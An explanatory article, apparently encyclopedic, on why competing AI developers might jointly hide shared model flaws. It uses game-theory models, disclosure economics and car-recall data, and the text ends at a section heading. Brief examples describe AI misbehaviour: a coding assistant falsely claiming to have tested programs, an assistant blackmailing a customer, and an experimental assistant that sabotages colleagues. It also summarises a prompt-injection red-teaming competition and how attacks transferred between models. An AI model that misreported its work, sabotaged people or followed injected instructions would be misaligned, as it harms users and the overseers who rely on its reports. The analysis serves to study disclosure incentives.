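# Incentives for competing AI developers to jointly conceal shared failure modes

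## What a shared failure mode is, and what counts as concealing it together

AI developers are companies that train and release advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They compete for the same customers, but they use similar training methods, draw on overlapping data and sometimes buy from the same suppliers, so their models can fail in similar ways. A shared failure mode is a way of failing that the systems of two or more competing developers have in common because of a single cause. For example, two companies' chatbots share a failure mode if both misstate a drug dose because they learned it from the same faulty web page, but not if one learned it from that page and the other misstates it because of a programming error. Developers can share a failure mode without having discussed it or knowing that the other has it.

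A developer that finds such a flaw can keep quiet or disclose it, meaning tell someone outside the company. Disclosure can protect users and let rivals repair their own models, but it can also drive away customers, lead to lawsuits or help attackers. Makers of cars, medicines and software have long faced similar choices. In 2026, four AI developers separately disclosed testing breaches.

A failure need not have hurt anyone yet. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a common system of reporting AI problems, defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, or some other undesirable effect, and an "incident" as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy breach. Flaws are easier to conceal because an incident often leaves a victim who can complain.

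### Why rival systems fail alike

One likely cause of shared failures is overlap in training methods and data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing records of multiple-choice exam answers from language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

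Random picking is a weak baseline, because many exam questions have one wrong option that both people and models tend to choose. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as one would expect, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Shared training would explain this, and errors in the answer key would explain part of it, since two good models would then agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

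*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated stock trading. The researchers put seven models through 64 scenarios and isolated the part of each model's trading that was not explained by the gap between a stock's price and its true value. More capable models were more alike in this unexplained trading. Having the same developer made no significant difference, though a modest effect could easily be missed with only 21 pairs of models. In another simulation, every trading model received the same false commentary about what the stock was worth. Models from Anthropic and Google, which had always traded in the right direction with neutral commentary, did so between 42% and 68% of the time with the false commentary. Ross and colleagues suggest overlapping data and similar training objectives as an explanation, but they did not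 test it.

Forecasting gives a third measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. It is fairly safe to say, then, that models from rival developers often err together, though the reason is less certain.

Developers can also come to share a flaw through a common supplier or tester. Two developers may buy training examples from the same contractor, or hire the same firm to test their models, and if the firm's tests miss a weakness, both will release models that have it. A company that builds on another company's openly released model also inherits that model's weaknesses. In the larger dataset of Kim and colleagues, pairs of models with the same base architecture gave matching wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than otherwise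 comparable pairs. If the flaw comes from a supplier or tester, that firm may notice the pattern before any developer does, because it works with several of them.

Finally, an attack that works on one model may work on others. The best recent evidence concerns indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and no model withstood every attack. The organisers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on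 the model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that attacks in an earlier contest also often transferred between models.

Some of this transfer may come from the contest, since participants could adapt what worked on one model for the next. The transfer was also lopsided. Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, 0% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that finds a vulnerability in a well-defended model therefore has good reason to suspect that its rivals' models share it, while the developer of a weak model has much less.

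### Four kinds of silence

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, both sell coding assistants. Alder discovers that its assistant sometimes falsely reports that it has tested a program.

Suppose first that Birch's assistant doesn't have the fault. If Alder tells nobody about the fault, Alder is concealing it alone.

Suppose both assistants have the fault because the two companies trained them the same way. Alder finds it and says nothing for fear of losing customers. Birch also finds it and says nothing on its lawyers' advice. This is parallel silence, in which each developer keeps quiet for its own reasons, without any agreement. Alder may or may not suspect that Birch has the same fault.

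In a pact of silence, the companies' heads of safety meet at a conference and agree that neither company will publish the failure. The agreement need not be written or explicit. It is enough for one to remark that it would be a pity for either company to raise the failure alone, and for the other to assure her that nobody will.

Or the two may agree to say nothing until 1 March, so that both can repair their assistants, and then publish the details. This is an embargo, an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date so that it can be fixed before publication. Security researchers routinely use embargoes for software flaws. If developers keep postponing the date with no repair in sight, an embargo becomes hard to tell from a pact.

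Only the pact and the embargo are joint in the strict sense. Parallel silence is joint in its effect, since Alder's and Birch's customers know no more than they would under a pact. Competition law draws the same distinction for prices. The OECD's *Unilateral Disclosure of Information with Anticompetitive Effects (e.g. Through Press Announcements)* (2012) explains that authorities almost universally condemn agreements to fix prices. They generally do not treat it as illegal when a few large companies reach high prices by watching one another, without an agreement, even though buyers may pay just as much. Economists see the same harm in both because they look at the outcome.

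Companies can also act in a grey area by signalling their intentions without agreeing to anything, for instance by announcing a planned price increase in the press. An AI developer could similarly declare in public that it never comments on unfixed weaknesses, hoping that its rivals will adopt the same rule. An outsider who sees only that several companies are silent cannot tell how that silence came about.

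### Four audiences for disclosure

A developer can disclose a flaw to its rivals, a regulator, the people affected or the public, and telling one does not necessarily inform the others. If Alder tells Birch, Birch can repair its assistant. A regulator may be able to order a repair or a warning. Customers who hear of the flaw can go back and test their programs. Publication reaches all of them, along with journalists, investors and anyone who wants to exploit the flaw.

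So rivals can tell each other everything they know about a flaw and still conceal it from everyone else. Alder and Birch might swap full technical details and correct the next version of each assistant without telling anyone else. Future customers would be safer, but existing ones would still rely on untested programs. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how outsiders could check developers' claims, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) note that incidents can be known publicly or privately, with or without the organisation's name. A register open only to developers would count as sharing incidents, but users and the public still wouldn't know about them.

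A developer may also share a flaw without knowing it. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default. Someone who discovers a flaw affecting many developers' systems has to report it to each of them, and a developer the finder overlooks may never hear of it.

The organisers of the prompt-injection competition shared different data with different groups. According to Dziemian and colleagues, each participating developer received the attack data on its own models and on models whose weights anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, received all of the data. The public got the success rates for each named model but only 95 of the successful attacks, none of which worked on any model with private weights. Withholding the rest was a precaution rather than concealment,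 because publishing working attacks would have helped attackers. But it left each developer knowing less about its rivals' weaknesses than the two government bodies did.

### Why silence can last

Brundage and colleagues (2020) wrote that the organisation that shares an incident bears the harm, such as bad publicity, while the benefits go to everyone who learns from it. In a 2021 follow-up in *Science*, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues argued that damage to its reputation discourages any single developer from sharing incidents, especially if it cannot trust its competitors to share similar ones. They called this "a classic collective action problem", a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it does better by not cooperating.

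The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence, say ten years. If both confess, both get early parole and serve, say, five. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge, with a sentence of perhaps one year each. Confessing shortens a robber's sentence whatever his partner does, from one year to nothing if the partner stays silent and from ten years to five if the partner confesses. So both confess and serve five years, although each would have served one if both had stayed silent.

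An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual confession is an equilibrium, but mutual silence is not, because either robber would gain by confessing. Even a promise of silence made before the robbery would not help them unless they could punish whoever broke it.

Silence among AI developers can be either cooperation or a failure to cooperate. If each developer would gain by being the one to come forward, staying silent is cooperation, as it is for the robbers. It suits them all, but it will not last without a pact and a way to enforce it. In the situation that Avin and colleagues describe, sharing is the cooperative act and each developer is tempted to stay silent, so silence holds without a pact. Cooperation among companies is also not always good for others. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and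 Hadfield, 2019) points out that a price war is a collective action problem for the companies in it but benefits their customers.

In a coordination game, by contrast, each party does best by matching the other. Drivers, for example, keep to whichever side of the road other drivers use. Keeping right and keeping left are both equilibria, and a driver has good reason to follow the local custom even when no police officer is watching.

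The stag hunt is a coordination game in which one equilibrium is better for everyone but riskier. Two hunters must decide separately whether to hunt a stag, which takes both of them, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone brings nothing. The game then has one equilibrium in which both hunt the stag and another in which both hunt hares.

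Whether a hunter should go after the stag depends on how far she trusts the other hunter. Askell and colleagues give the general rule. Let p be the probability that the other party cooperates, and let a be the value of cooperating together, b of cooperating alone, c of holding back while the other cooperates, and d of both holding back. Cooperating is the better choice when p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d. For the hunter, a is 4, b is 0, and c and d are both 3, so the rule becomes 4p > 3. She should go after the stag only if she thinks the other hunter is more than 75% likely to come.

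Askell and colleagues consider the stag hunt easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the parties will cooperate if each is confident enough that the other will, whereas a prisoner who is certain of his partner's silence still gains by confessing. But if disclosure among developers is a stag hunt, a developer willing to disclose a flaw alongside its rivals may keep quiet for years only because it doubts they would join in.

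## When silence pays: the choice facing two developers with the same flaw

Suppose that Alder and Birch, the two makers of coding assistants, both know that their assistants share a flaw. Each must decide whether to disclose it to the public or stay silent, without knowing what the other will do. Five quantities describe what they stand to lose:

- q is the chance that the flaw comes out anyway if both stay silent, for instance through a leak or an outside tester.
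- H is the loss that each developer suffers if it does.
- F is the loss to a developer that discloses alone.
- J is the loss to each if both disclose.
- R is the loss to a developer that stays silent while its rival discloses.

The losses are net of anything the company gains, and include departing customers, lawsuits, fines and hurried repairs. They can be measured in any unit, such as millions of dollars. If both developers stay silent, each loses H with probability q and otherwise nothing, so the average loss is qH.

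| | Birch stays silent | Birch discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Alder stays silent | Each loses qH on average | Alder loses R, Birch loses F |
| Alder discloses | Alder loses F, Birch loses R | Each loses J |

If Birch stays silent, Alder loses qH by also staying silent and F by disclosing. The companies are alike, so Birch faces the same losses if Alder stays silent. Mutual silence is therefore an equilibrium when qH is at most F. If one company discloses, the other loses J by also disclosing and R by staying silent, so mutual disclosure is an equilibrium when J is at most R.

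Both conditions can hold at once, and then the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium the companies reach. The condition for silence also does not include J, so silence is stable if a company would lose enough by disclosing first and alone, however little the two would lose by disclosing together.

### Three cases

In all three cases H is 100, J is 15 and R is 25, so joint disclosure is always an equilibrium and only the status of silence changes.

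If the flaw has a 10% chance of coming out (q = 0.1) and a developer that discloses alone loses 30, both developers stay silent without needing an agreement, because each loses only 10 on average by doing so. They would still choose silence if they met to discuss disclosure, because each would lose 15 by disclosing jointly.

If the chance of exposure rises to 20% and F stays at 30, each developer loses 20 when both stay silent. That is less than it would lose by disclosing alone, so silence is still stable. But both would now rather disclose together and lose 15 each. If they stay silent, they have failed to coordinate, as in a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues give a rule for such games, under which Alder should disclose only if it thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do the same. At exactly 50%, disclosing and staying silent both lead to an average loss of 22.5.

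Finally, suppose the chance of exposure is 10% again, but a developer that discloses alone loses only 5 because its candour wins customers from its silent rival. If Birch stays silent, Alder loses 5 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent. If Birch discloses, Alder loses 15 by disclosing and 25 by staying silent. Birch faces the same choice, so both disclose and lose 15 each, although each would have lost only 10 if both had stayed silent. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and to stay silent they would need a pact and some way to punish whoever breaks it.

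When J is 15, the first-mover penalty (F minus J) is 15 if F is 30 and −10 if F is 5. A negative penalty means that going first is an advantage.

With F at 30, silence is stable for any q up to 0.3, but it is better for the developers than joint disclosure only when q is below 0.15. Between those values, they can be stuck in silence even though both would prefer joint disclosure. To judge which of two equilibria is more likely, game theorists often ask which choice is the better bet against a rival who is equally likely to do either. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) used this test to predict whether careful or careless work would spread among AI developers that copy their more successful rivals. For Alder and Birch, the test favours silence when qH + R is less than F + J, which means when q is below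 0.2. If the chance of exposure is 17%, for example, both would lose less by disclosing together, but silence is still the safer bet.

A low R creates a different problem. Suppose a silent developer loses only 10 when its rival discloses, because the public blames the company that spoke and ignores the other. With q at 0.2 and F at 30, each developer now loses less by staying silent, whatever its rival does. It loses 20 instead of 30 if the rival is silent, and 10 instead of 15 if the rival discloses. Both therefore stay silent and lose 20 each, although they would lose only 15 each if both disclosed. Avin and colleagues described this collective action problem.

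### Silence over a stream of flaws

Developers keep releasing new models and finding new flaws in them, so Alder and Birch may face the same choice many times. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, repetition lets a player use its current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones. Suppose F is 5 and each developer follows what game theorists call a grim strategy, staying quiet until the other discloses a flaw and then disclosing every later flaw.

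Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a company gives to a loss on the next flaw compared with the same loss now. A developer that never breaks the silence loses 10 on every flaw, and the discounted total is 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, or 10/(1 − δ). A developer that breaks it loses 5 now and 15 on every later flaw, a total of 5 + 15δ/(1 − δ). Silence holds when

10/(1 − δ) ≤ 5 + 15δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≤ 5 + 10δ, so δ must be at least one half. In general, δ must be at least (qH − F)/(J − F). Breaking the silence saves 5 once but costs an extra 5 every time after that.

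For two secure companies that find one shared flaw a year, δ is likely to be well above one half. At an interest rate of 10%, it would be about 0.91. But δ also depends on the chance that both companies will still be rivals and share another flaw. If that chance is only 50%, δ falls to about 0.45, which is too low to sustain silence. A developer that is close to bankruptcy, or that expects to leave its rivals far behind, is therefore a poor partner in a pact.

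The threat behind the pact is credible because a developer's best reply to the other's full disclosure is to disclose too. Public disclosure also makes it easy to see who broke the pact. An anonymous leak or a confidential report to a regulator would be harder to punish.

Repetition makes silence possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both companies knew which shared flaw would be their last, each would disclose that one, since the other would have no later flaw on which to retaliate. Neither would then have anything to lose by disclosing the flaw before it, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this puzzle the Chainstore Paradox. If there is no known last flaw, steady silence and steady disclosure can both be equilibria.

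Bertomeu and Liang (2015), in *Disclosure Policy and Industry Fluctuations*, modelled a small group of companies that repeatedly set prices and choose what to disclose. The companies mostly disclosed nothing when the industry was highly concentrated or when capital was cheap. Cheap capital works like a high discount factor because it gives future losses more weight. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, which suggests that they too would tend to stay silent, though Bertomeu and Liang studied information about business conditions rather than product faults.

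### The harm that developers do not pay for

So far the model has included only the developers' losses. Let X be the extra harm that a secret flaw does to everyone else, which neither company bears. In the case where silence suits both developers, they lose a total of 20 by staying silent and 30 by both disclosing. If X is more than 10, silence is worse for society as a whole. But X appears in neither equilibrium condition, so Alder and Birch would make the same choice even if X were 1,000.

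This sum is rough, because some of the developers' losses are gains for others, such as sales that go to another company. X can also be negative, if publication would help attackers before anyone could repair the flaw. Where X is large, though, outsiders are better off when the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because competition then pushes both to disclose. A pact to stay silent that left each of them 5 better off could harm the public by far more.

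The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider problem as a market failure in which the cost of developing a product does not reflect its total cost to society, and companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Such harms also tend to make q low, since the damage is hard to connect to the flaw.

Developers' interests can conflict even when harm to outsiders is ignored. In the model of Han and colleagues, careless developers work faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. If carelessness doubles their speed and the prize for winning is large, careful work is better for the developers as a group once the risk of disaster exceeds 50%, but it spreads among them only once the risk exceeds about 83%. Counting harm to other people, which these payoffs leave out, would widen the range of risks at which carelessness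 spreads even though careful work would be better.

Securities filings give some evidence that companies mainly report risks to themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 filings by 328 companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Those companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. For half of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the company mentioned that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and successful attacks, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. All of the incidents were already in public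 databases, so the study can't show how many flaws remain hidden.

Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its first public sale of shares is another example. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about risks to everyone else. That is partly a matter of law, since a prospectus exists to inform investors. But according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more damage than the whole insurance industry can cover. This bears on H because a company can lose no more than it is worth plus whatever its insurers pay. Beyond that point, a worse disaster adds to X but not to H.

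### What raises and lowers each quantity

For AI developers, q is probably rising because AI makes flaws cheaper to find. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a study of how to release powerful models responsibly, argues that as the cost of searching for software flaws approaches zero, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them. Business partners also look for flaws. Fortune (2026) described media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, got Anthropic's Fable model to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, and export controls followed. Some reports said Amazon had told Anthropic first.

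A shared flaw is also harder to keep secret than one company's flaw, because more people can find or leak it. If each company has an independent 10% chance of letting it out, the chance that at least one will is 19% for two companies and 41% for five. With H at 100 and F at 30, silence would suit one company acting alone. Two companies would be close to failing to coordinate, and with five, silence would not be stable unless F rose with the number of rivals.

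Research on cyber-attacks offers rough counterparts to F and H. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company promptly disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders discovered an attack the company had not disclosed. If the attacks had been equally serious, F would have been about a fifth of H, and silence would have been stable whenever the chance of exposure was below 20%.

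Companies tended to hide the more serious attacks, however, and disclosing those would presumably have cost more than 0.72%, which would make the true threshold higher. The researchers estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already see a 40% chance that it has occurred. That figure measures investors' suspicions, not q, the chance of eventual exposure, but it suggests that managers will stay silent even when exposure is fairly likely.

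H also depends on what the company said beforehand. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and others in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. But a general warning in a filing reveals much less than disclosing a known flaw would, so a developer might lower H with such a warning and still conceal the flaw.

Competition can lead a developer to give F more weight than qH. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI companies the most pressing threat to survival is probably falling behind competitors, not a rare and uncertain liability. Disclosure causes an immediate loss, perhaps during a funding round. The loss from exposure may never come, or may come only after the company has already failed for other reasons.

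F can also be low, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that has already repaired its own model can announce the flaw and the repair together, leaving customers to wonder about its rival. A reputation for safety might help it do so. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its attention to safety. Such a company might earn credit for disclosing a flaw, or it might lose more than others would because customers had expected better.

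### When one company's failure hurts the whole industry

F, J and R also depend on whether customers blame one company or AI in general. One argument is that this differs between capability failures, in which a model can't do what a customer wants, and safety failures, in which it does something harmful. If Alder's assistant can't fix a customer's program, the customer can try Birch's, see that it works and switch. But if Alder's assistant blackmails a customer, the customer may give up on AI assistants altogether, because Birch can't easily prove that its own would never do the same. Such failures are rare, so to be 95% confident that they happen less than once in 10,000 uses, Birch would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

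A capability failure would then have a high F and a low R, since the developer that admits to it loses customers to its rival, and this favours silence. With a safety failure, F, J and R would be closer together, because the public would react in much the same way whoever spoke. If all three were 15, silence would be stable only when qH was at most 15, which is also when it would suit both developers. The failure to coordinate and the prisoner's dilemma would both disappear. The rivals would choose as a single company would, but they would still ignore the harm to outsiders.

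If Birch's safety failure would hurt Alder, Alder gains by telling Birch about the flaw and how to repair it. For the same reason, Alder would rather Birch didn't tell the public. Developers might therefore share safety findings freely with one another but have a common interest in keeping them from everyone else. They would also spend too little on safety, since part of the benefit would go to their rivals.

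Ortutay quotes Anthropic warning investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models were not at fault. Companies list risks like this partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such damage is.

Experiments give the argument some support. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024), about 700 Americans read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a person. In one version the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software, used the damage as an excuse to fall behind, and disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other it followed normal procedure. People who read about the misconduct thought worse of the assistant and of other assistants of the same kind, whether chatbots or humans. In a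 second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and participants were asked about AIs or humans in general. The AI's misconduct still lowered their opinion of AIs, but the human's did not affect their opinion of humans. The experiments measured moral judgements of an imaginary assistant rather than purchases or choices between competing brands.

Ordinary mistakes seem to spread blame too, which weakens the contrast between safety and capability. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. An AI's error lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's error lowered their opinion of other humans.

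Customers can also distinguish between AI companies when one of them is clearly responsible for what upset them. In February 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to loosen its limits on military use, and OpenAI agreed to a military contract. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* cites an estimate by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on 28 February. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude overtook ChatGPT in US app downloads the same day. The dispute was over company policy, not a hidden flaw, but it showed how quickly users can switch.

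Some safety failures are easy to compare across models. Anyone can check whether a model refuses harmless requests, and the prompt-injection competition run by Dziemian and colleagues produced attack success rates for each named model. When outsiders can measure a weakness, a developer with a stronger model has more reason to draw attention to it. The argument that silence pays therefore fits rare and alarming failures best.

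### Unequal companies, uncertain odds and time

The model treats Alder and Birch as equals, but real developers are not equal. Suppose q is 0.1, and Alder would lose 5 by disclosing alone while Birch would lose 30. Alder discloses, because it would lose 10 by staying silent. Birch then follows, because it would now lose 15 by disclosing and 25 by staying silent. Whether silence lasts therefore depends on the developer with the most to gain from ending it. A group of five or six rivals of different sizes is more likely than a pair to include a developer like Alder.

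The model also assumes that both developers know q, the probability of exposure, and know that they share the flaw. In practice they may disagree about q, and the one that thinks exposure is more likely has the stronger reason to disclose. A developer that is unsure whether its rival has the same flaw can't tell whether it would take the blame alone if it disclosed. A developer's losses could also depend on the law and on what outsiders infer from its silence.

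The longer a flaw remains, the more likely it is to come out. A flaw with a 10% chance of coming out each year has a 34% chance of doing so within four years. With H at 100 and F at 30, that makes silence the worse choice for a company that expects to leave the flaw in place. If the company plans to retire the model in six months, the same flaw may be worth hiding.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a related problem, in which two AI companies choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. Giving more weight to the future, a greater danger from racing and faster progress in safety all favour restraint over racing, though faster progress in safety does not by itself rule out a race. Patience helps the companies in that model to avoid a shared danger, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it helps Alder and Birch to conceal their shared flaw.

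Companies also don't have to choose at the same time. When q is 0.2 and F is 30, Alder could disclose first and hope that Birch follows. If Birch followed at once, Alder would lose 15, less than the 20 it expects to lose by staying silent. If Birch delayed, Alder would also bear part of the first-mover penalty of 15. Disclosing first would still be better than silence if Alder bore less than a third of that penalty.

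## Why no one wants to disclose first: evidence from car recalls

In Alder and Birch's model, a developer loses nothing by staying silent unless the flaw comes out. But customers and investors might treat silence as a bad sign. If they do, a classic argument in economics predicts that companies will disclose even if no law requires it, because every company except the worst gains by showing that it isn't the worst. Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981.

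Suppose five carmakers sell similar cars with different numbers of hidden faults, and each knows its own test results. Buyers who saw the results would pay $20,000, $18,000, $16,000, $14,000 and $12,000 for the cars, from best to worst. If nobody publishes, buyers can't tell the cars apart and pay the average, $16,000. The two best carmakers therefore publish, since they can then charge more. The remaining three cars are worth $14,000 on average, so the maker of the $16,000 car publishes too. That lowers the average for the last two to $13,000, so the maker of the $14,000 car also publishes. Buyers then know that the last carmaker's car is the worst, even if it stays silent.

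*Learning to Disclose* (Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos, 2020) lists the assumptions behind this result. Outsiders must know that the company has the information and be able to trust what it publishes. Publishing must cost nothing, and everyone must correctly anticipate everyone else's reasoning.

Most of these conditions roughly held for American streetcar companies in the 1890s, when no law made them publish their earnings. In March 1895 a financial newspaper, the *Commercial & Financial Chronicle*, started a quarterly supplement that reported such figures to investors at no charge to the companies. Bourveau and colleagues found that about 75% of the companies disclosed their earnings in the first supplement, and almost all did by the eighth, in November 1896. Among the companies that held out at first, the more profitable ones tended to disclose sooner, as the theory predicts.

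The researchers suggest that the latecomers had to learn how investors would interpret silence. In the car example, a company that expects to get the average price if it stays silent will publish only if its car is worth more than $16,000. If it thinks one step further, it will realise that the two best carmakers will publish, which will lower the price a silent company gets. The data fit a model in which companies thought further ahead as the supplements went on, though the researchers accept that other models of learning might fit too.

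Investors knew that every streetcar company had earnings, but they can't be as sure that a carmaker or an AI developer has found a flaw.

### How silence survives

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can stop when outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to report. Suppose there are 100 carmakers, spread evenly over the five levels of quality. Half have tested their cars, and the rest can't prove that they haven't. If the tested carmakers at the two lowest levels keep quiet, the silent group contains 50 untested carmakers and 20 tested ones, whose cars are worth an average of $16,000 and $13,000 respectively. Buyers will pay the average for the whole group, about $15,100. The 20 tested carmakers would get less by publishing, so they stay silent, while tested carmakers at the $16,000 level would still get more by publishing.

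Hidden flaws in AI models fit this case well. If Alder doesn't say whether its assistant falsely claims to have tested programs, customers can't tell whether Alder found the fault or never looked for it.

Companies can also stay silent because disclosure is costly, as Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982. In the original example with five carmakers, suppose publishing costs each of them $1,500 per car. The best three still publish. The fourth would keep only $12,500 after paying to publish, compared with $13,000 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent along with the worst. A recall costs far more than publishing a test report, because the company also has to repair the cars. F, the loss from disclosing alone, can deter disclosure in the same way.

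Outsiders may also be unable to tell solid evidence from reassurance. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that AI companies can attract users by making their models seem trustworthy, for instance through flattery, instead of giving users information they can check. If this theoretical argument is right, publishing real evidence of safety gives a developer little advantage over one that only sounds safe, so unravelling would never start.

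### Why disclosures come in herds

In Dye's model, outsiders have a fixed view of how likely a silent company is to know something, but a rival's disclosure can change that view. *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics* (Dye and Sridharan, 1995) gives the example of Citibank, which announced how many of its loans to developing countries were in default. Other banks then made similar announcements. Likewise, after Chambers Development, a waste company, took a write-off, other waste companies did the same. Once one bank has counted its bad loans, investors suspect that other banks have too, so they read those banks' silence as bad news.

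Suppose one carmaker's announcement reveals that 90 of the 100 carmakers have tested their cars, instead of 50. If the only tested carmakers that stay silent are the 18 with the worst cars, worth $12,000 each, the silent group consists of those 18 and the 10 untested carmakers. Buyers will then pay about $13,400 for a car from a silent carmaker. A tested carmaker whose car is worth $14,000 could previously gain by hiding its results, but now does better by publishing them. Those with $12,000 cars still gain by staying silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from the untested carmakers.

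For Alder and Birch, this reasoning raises R, the loss from staying silent when a rival discloses. If Alder reveals a fault and explains that it came from a training method everyone uses, Birch's customers will suspect that Birch has the fault too and knows about it. The customers would have much less reason to suspect Birch if Alder blamed its own programmers.

Herding also occurs with ordinary business news. *Herd behavior in voluntary disclosure decisions* examined companies' forecasts of their capital spending, such as on buildings and machinery. A company was more likely to publish a forecast when a larger share of its industry had already done so. Managers may have learned from the others' choices, or they may have worried that holding out would hurt their reputation with investors.

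The prospect of a herd makes going first less costly, but a developer would do better still if a rival went first.

### Waiting for a rival's recall

*Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2021) looked for this kind of waiting in 3,117 car recalls announced in the United States between 1966 and 2013. The researchers separated recalls that started a cluster from those that followed and those that stood alone with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes others more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks.

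ExpertFile's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* (2021), a press release from Indiana University, reports that 73% of recalls occurred in 266 clusters. A cluster typically began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first.

The share-price penalty for the first recall in a cluster was as much as 67% larger than for later recalls. The advantage of following shrank as the cluster went on, and the penalty for going first grew with the time since the last cluster. However, share prices fell by less than 1% on average around the first recall, and the effect disappeared within about a month.

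In the researchers' theory, a carmaker that knows of a defect weighs the cost of leaving the cars on the road a little longer against the chance that a rival will announce a recall first. Suppose announcing first costs 25 and following costs 15, which makes the penalty for going first about two-thirds larger. If there is a 40% chance that a rival will announce a recall in the next month, waiting a month saves 0.4 × 10, or 4, on average. The carmaker waits if another month of accidents and legal risk costs it less than that. Once a rival has announced, further delay only reduces the advantage of following, so the carmaker should announce its own recall at once.

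The same figures can be used as F and J for Alder and Birch. With F at 25, J at 15 and H at 100, silence is stable until the chance of exposure reaches 25%, although both developers would prefer joint disclosure at anything above 15%. So even with a first-mover penalty at the top of the range found for carmakers, the two developers would be stuck only in the fairly narrow band between 15% and 25%. Only a larger penalty or a low R would keep them stuck when exposure is likely.

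According to ExpertFile, Toyota announced some of the fewest recalls, but 31% of them started a cluster of recalls, compared with 5% to 9% for other carmakers. George Ball, one of the researchers, concluded that companies are more likely to hide behind a competitor with an excellent reputation. If AI developers behave similarly, a disclosure by the developer with the best reputation for safety would prompt the most disclosures from others.

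### Other explanations for the clusters

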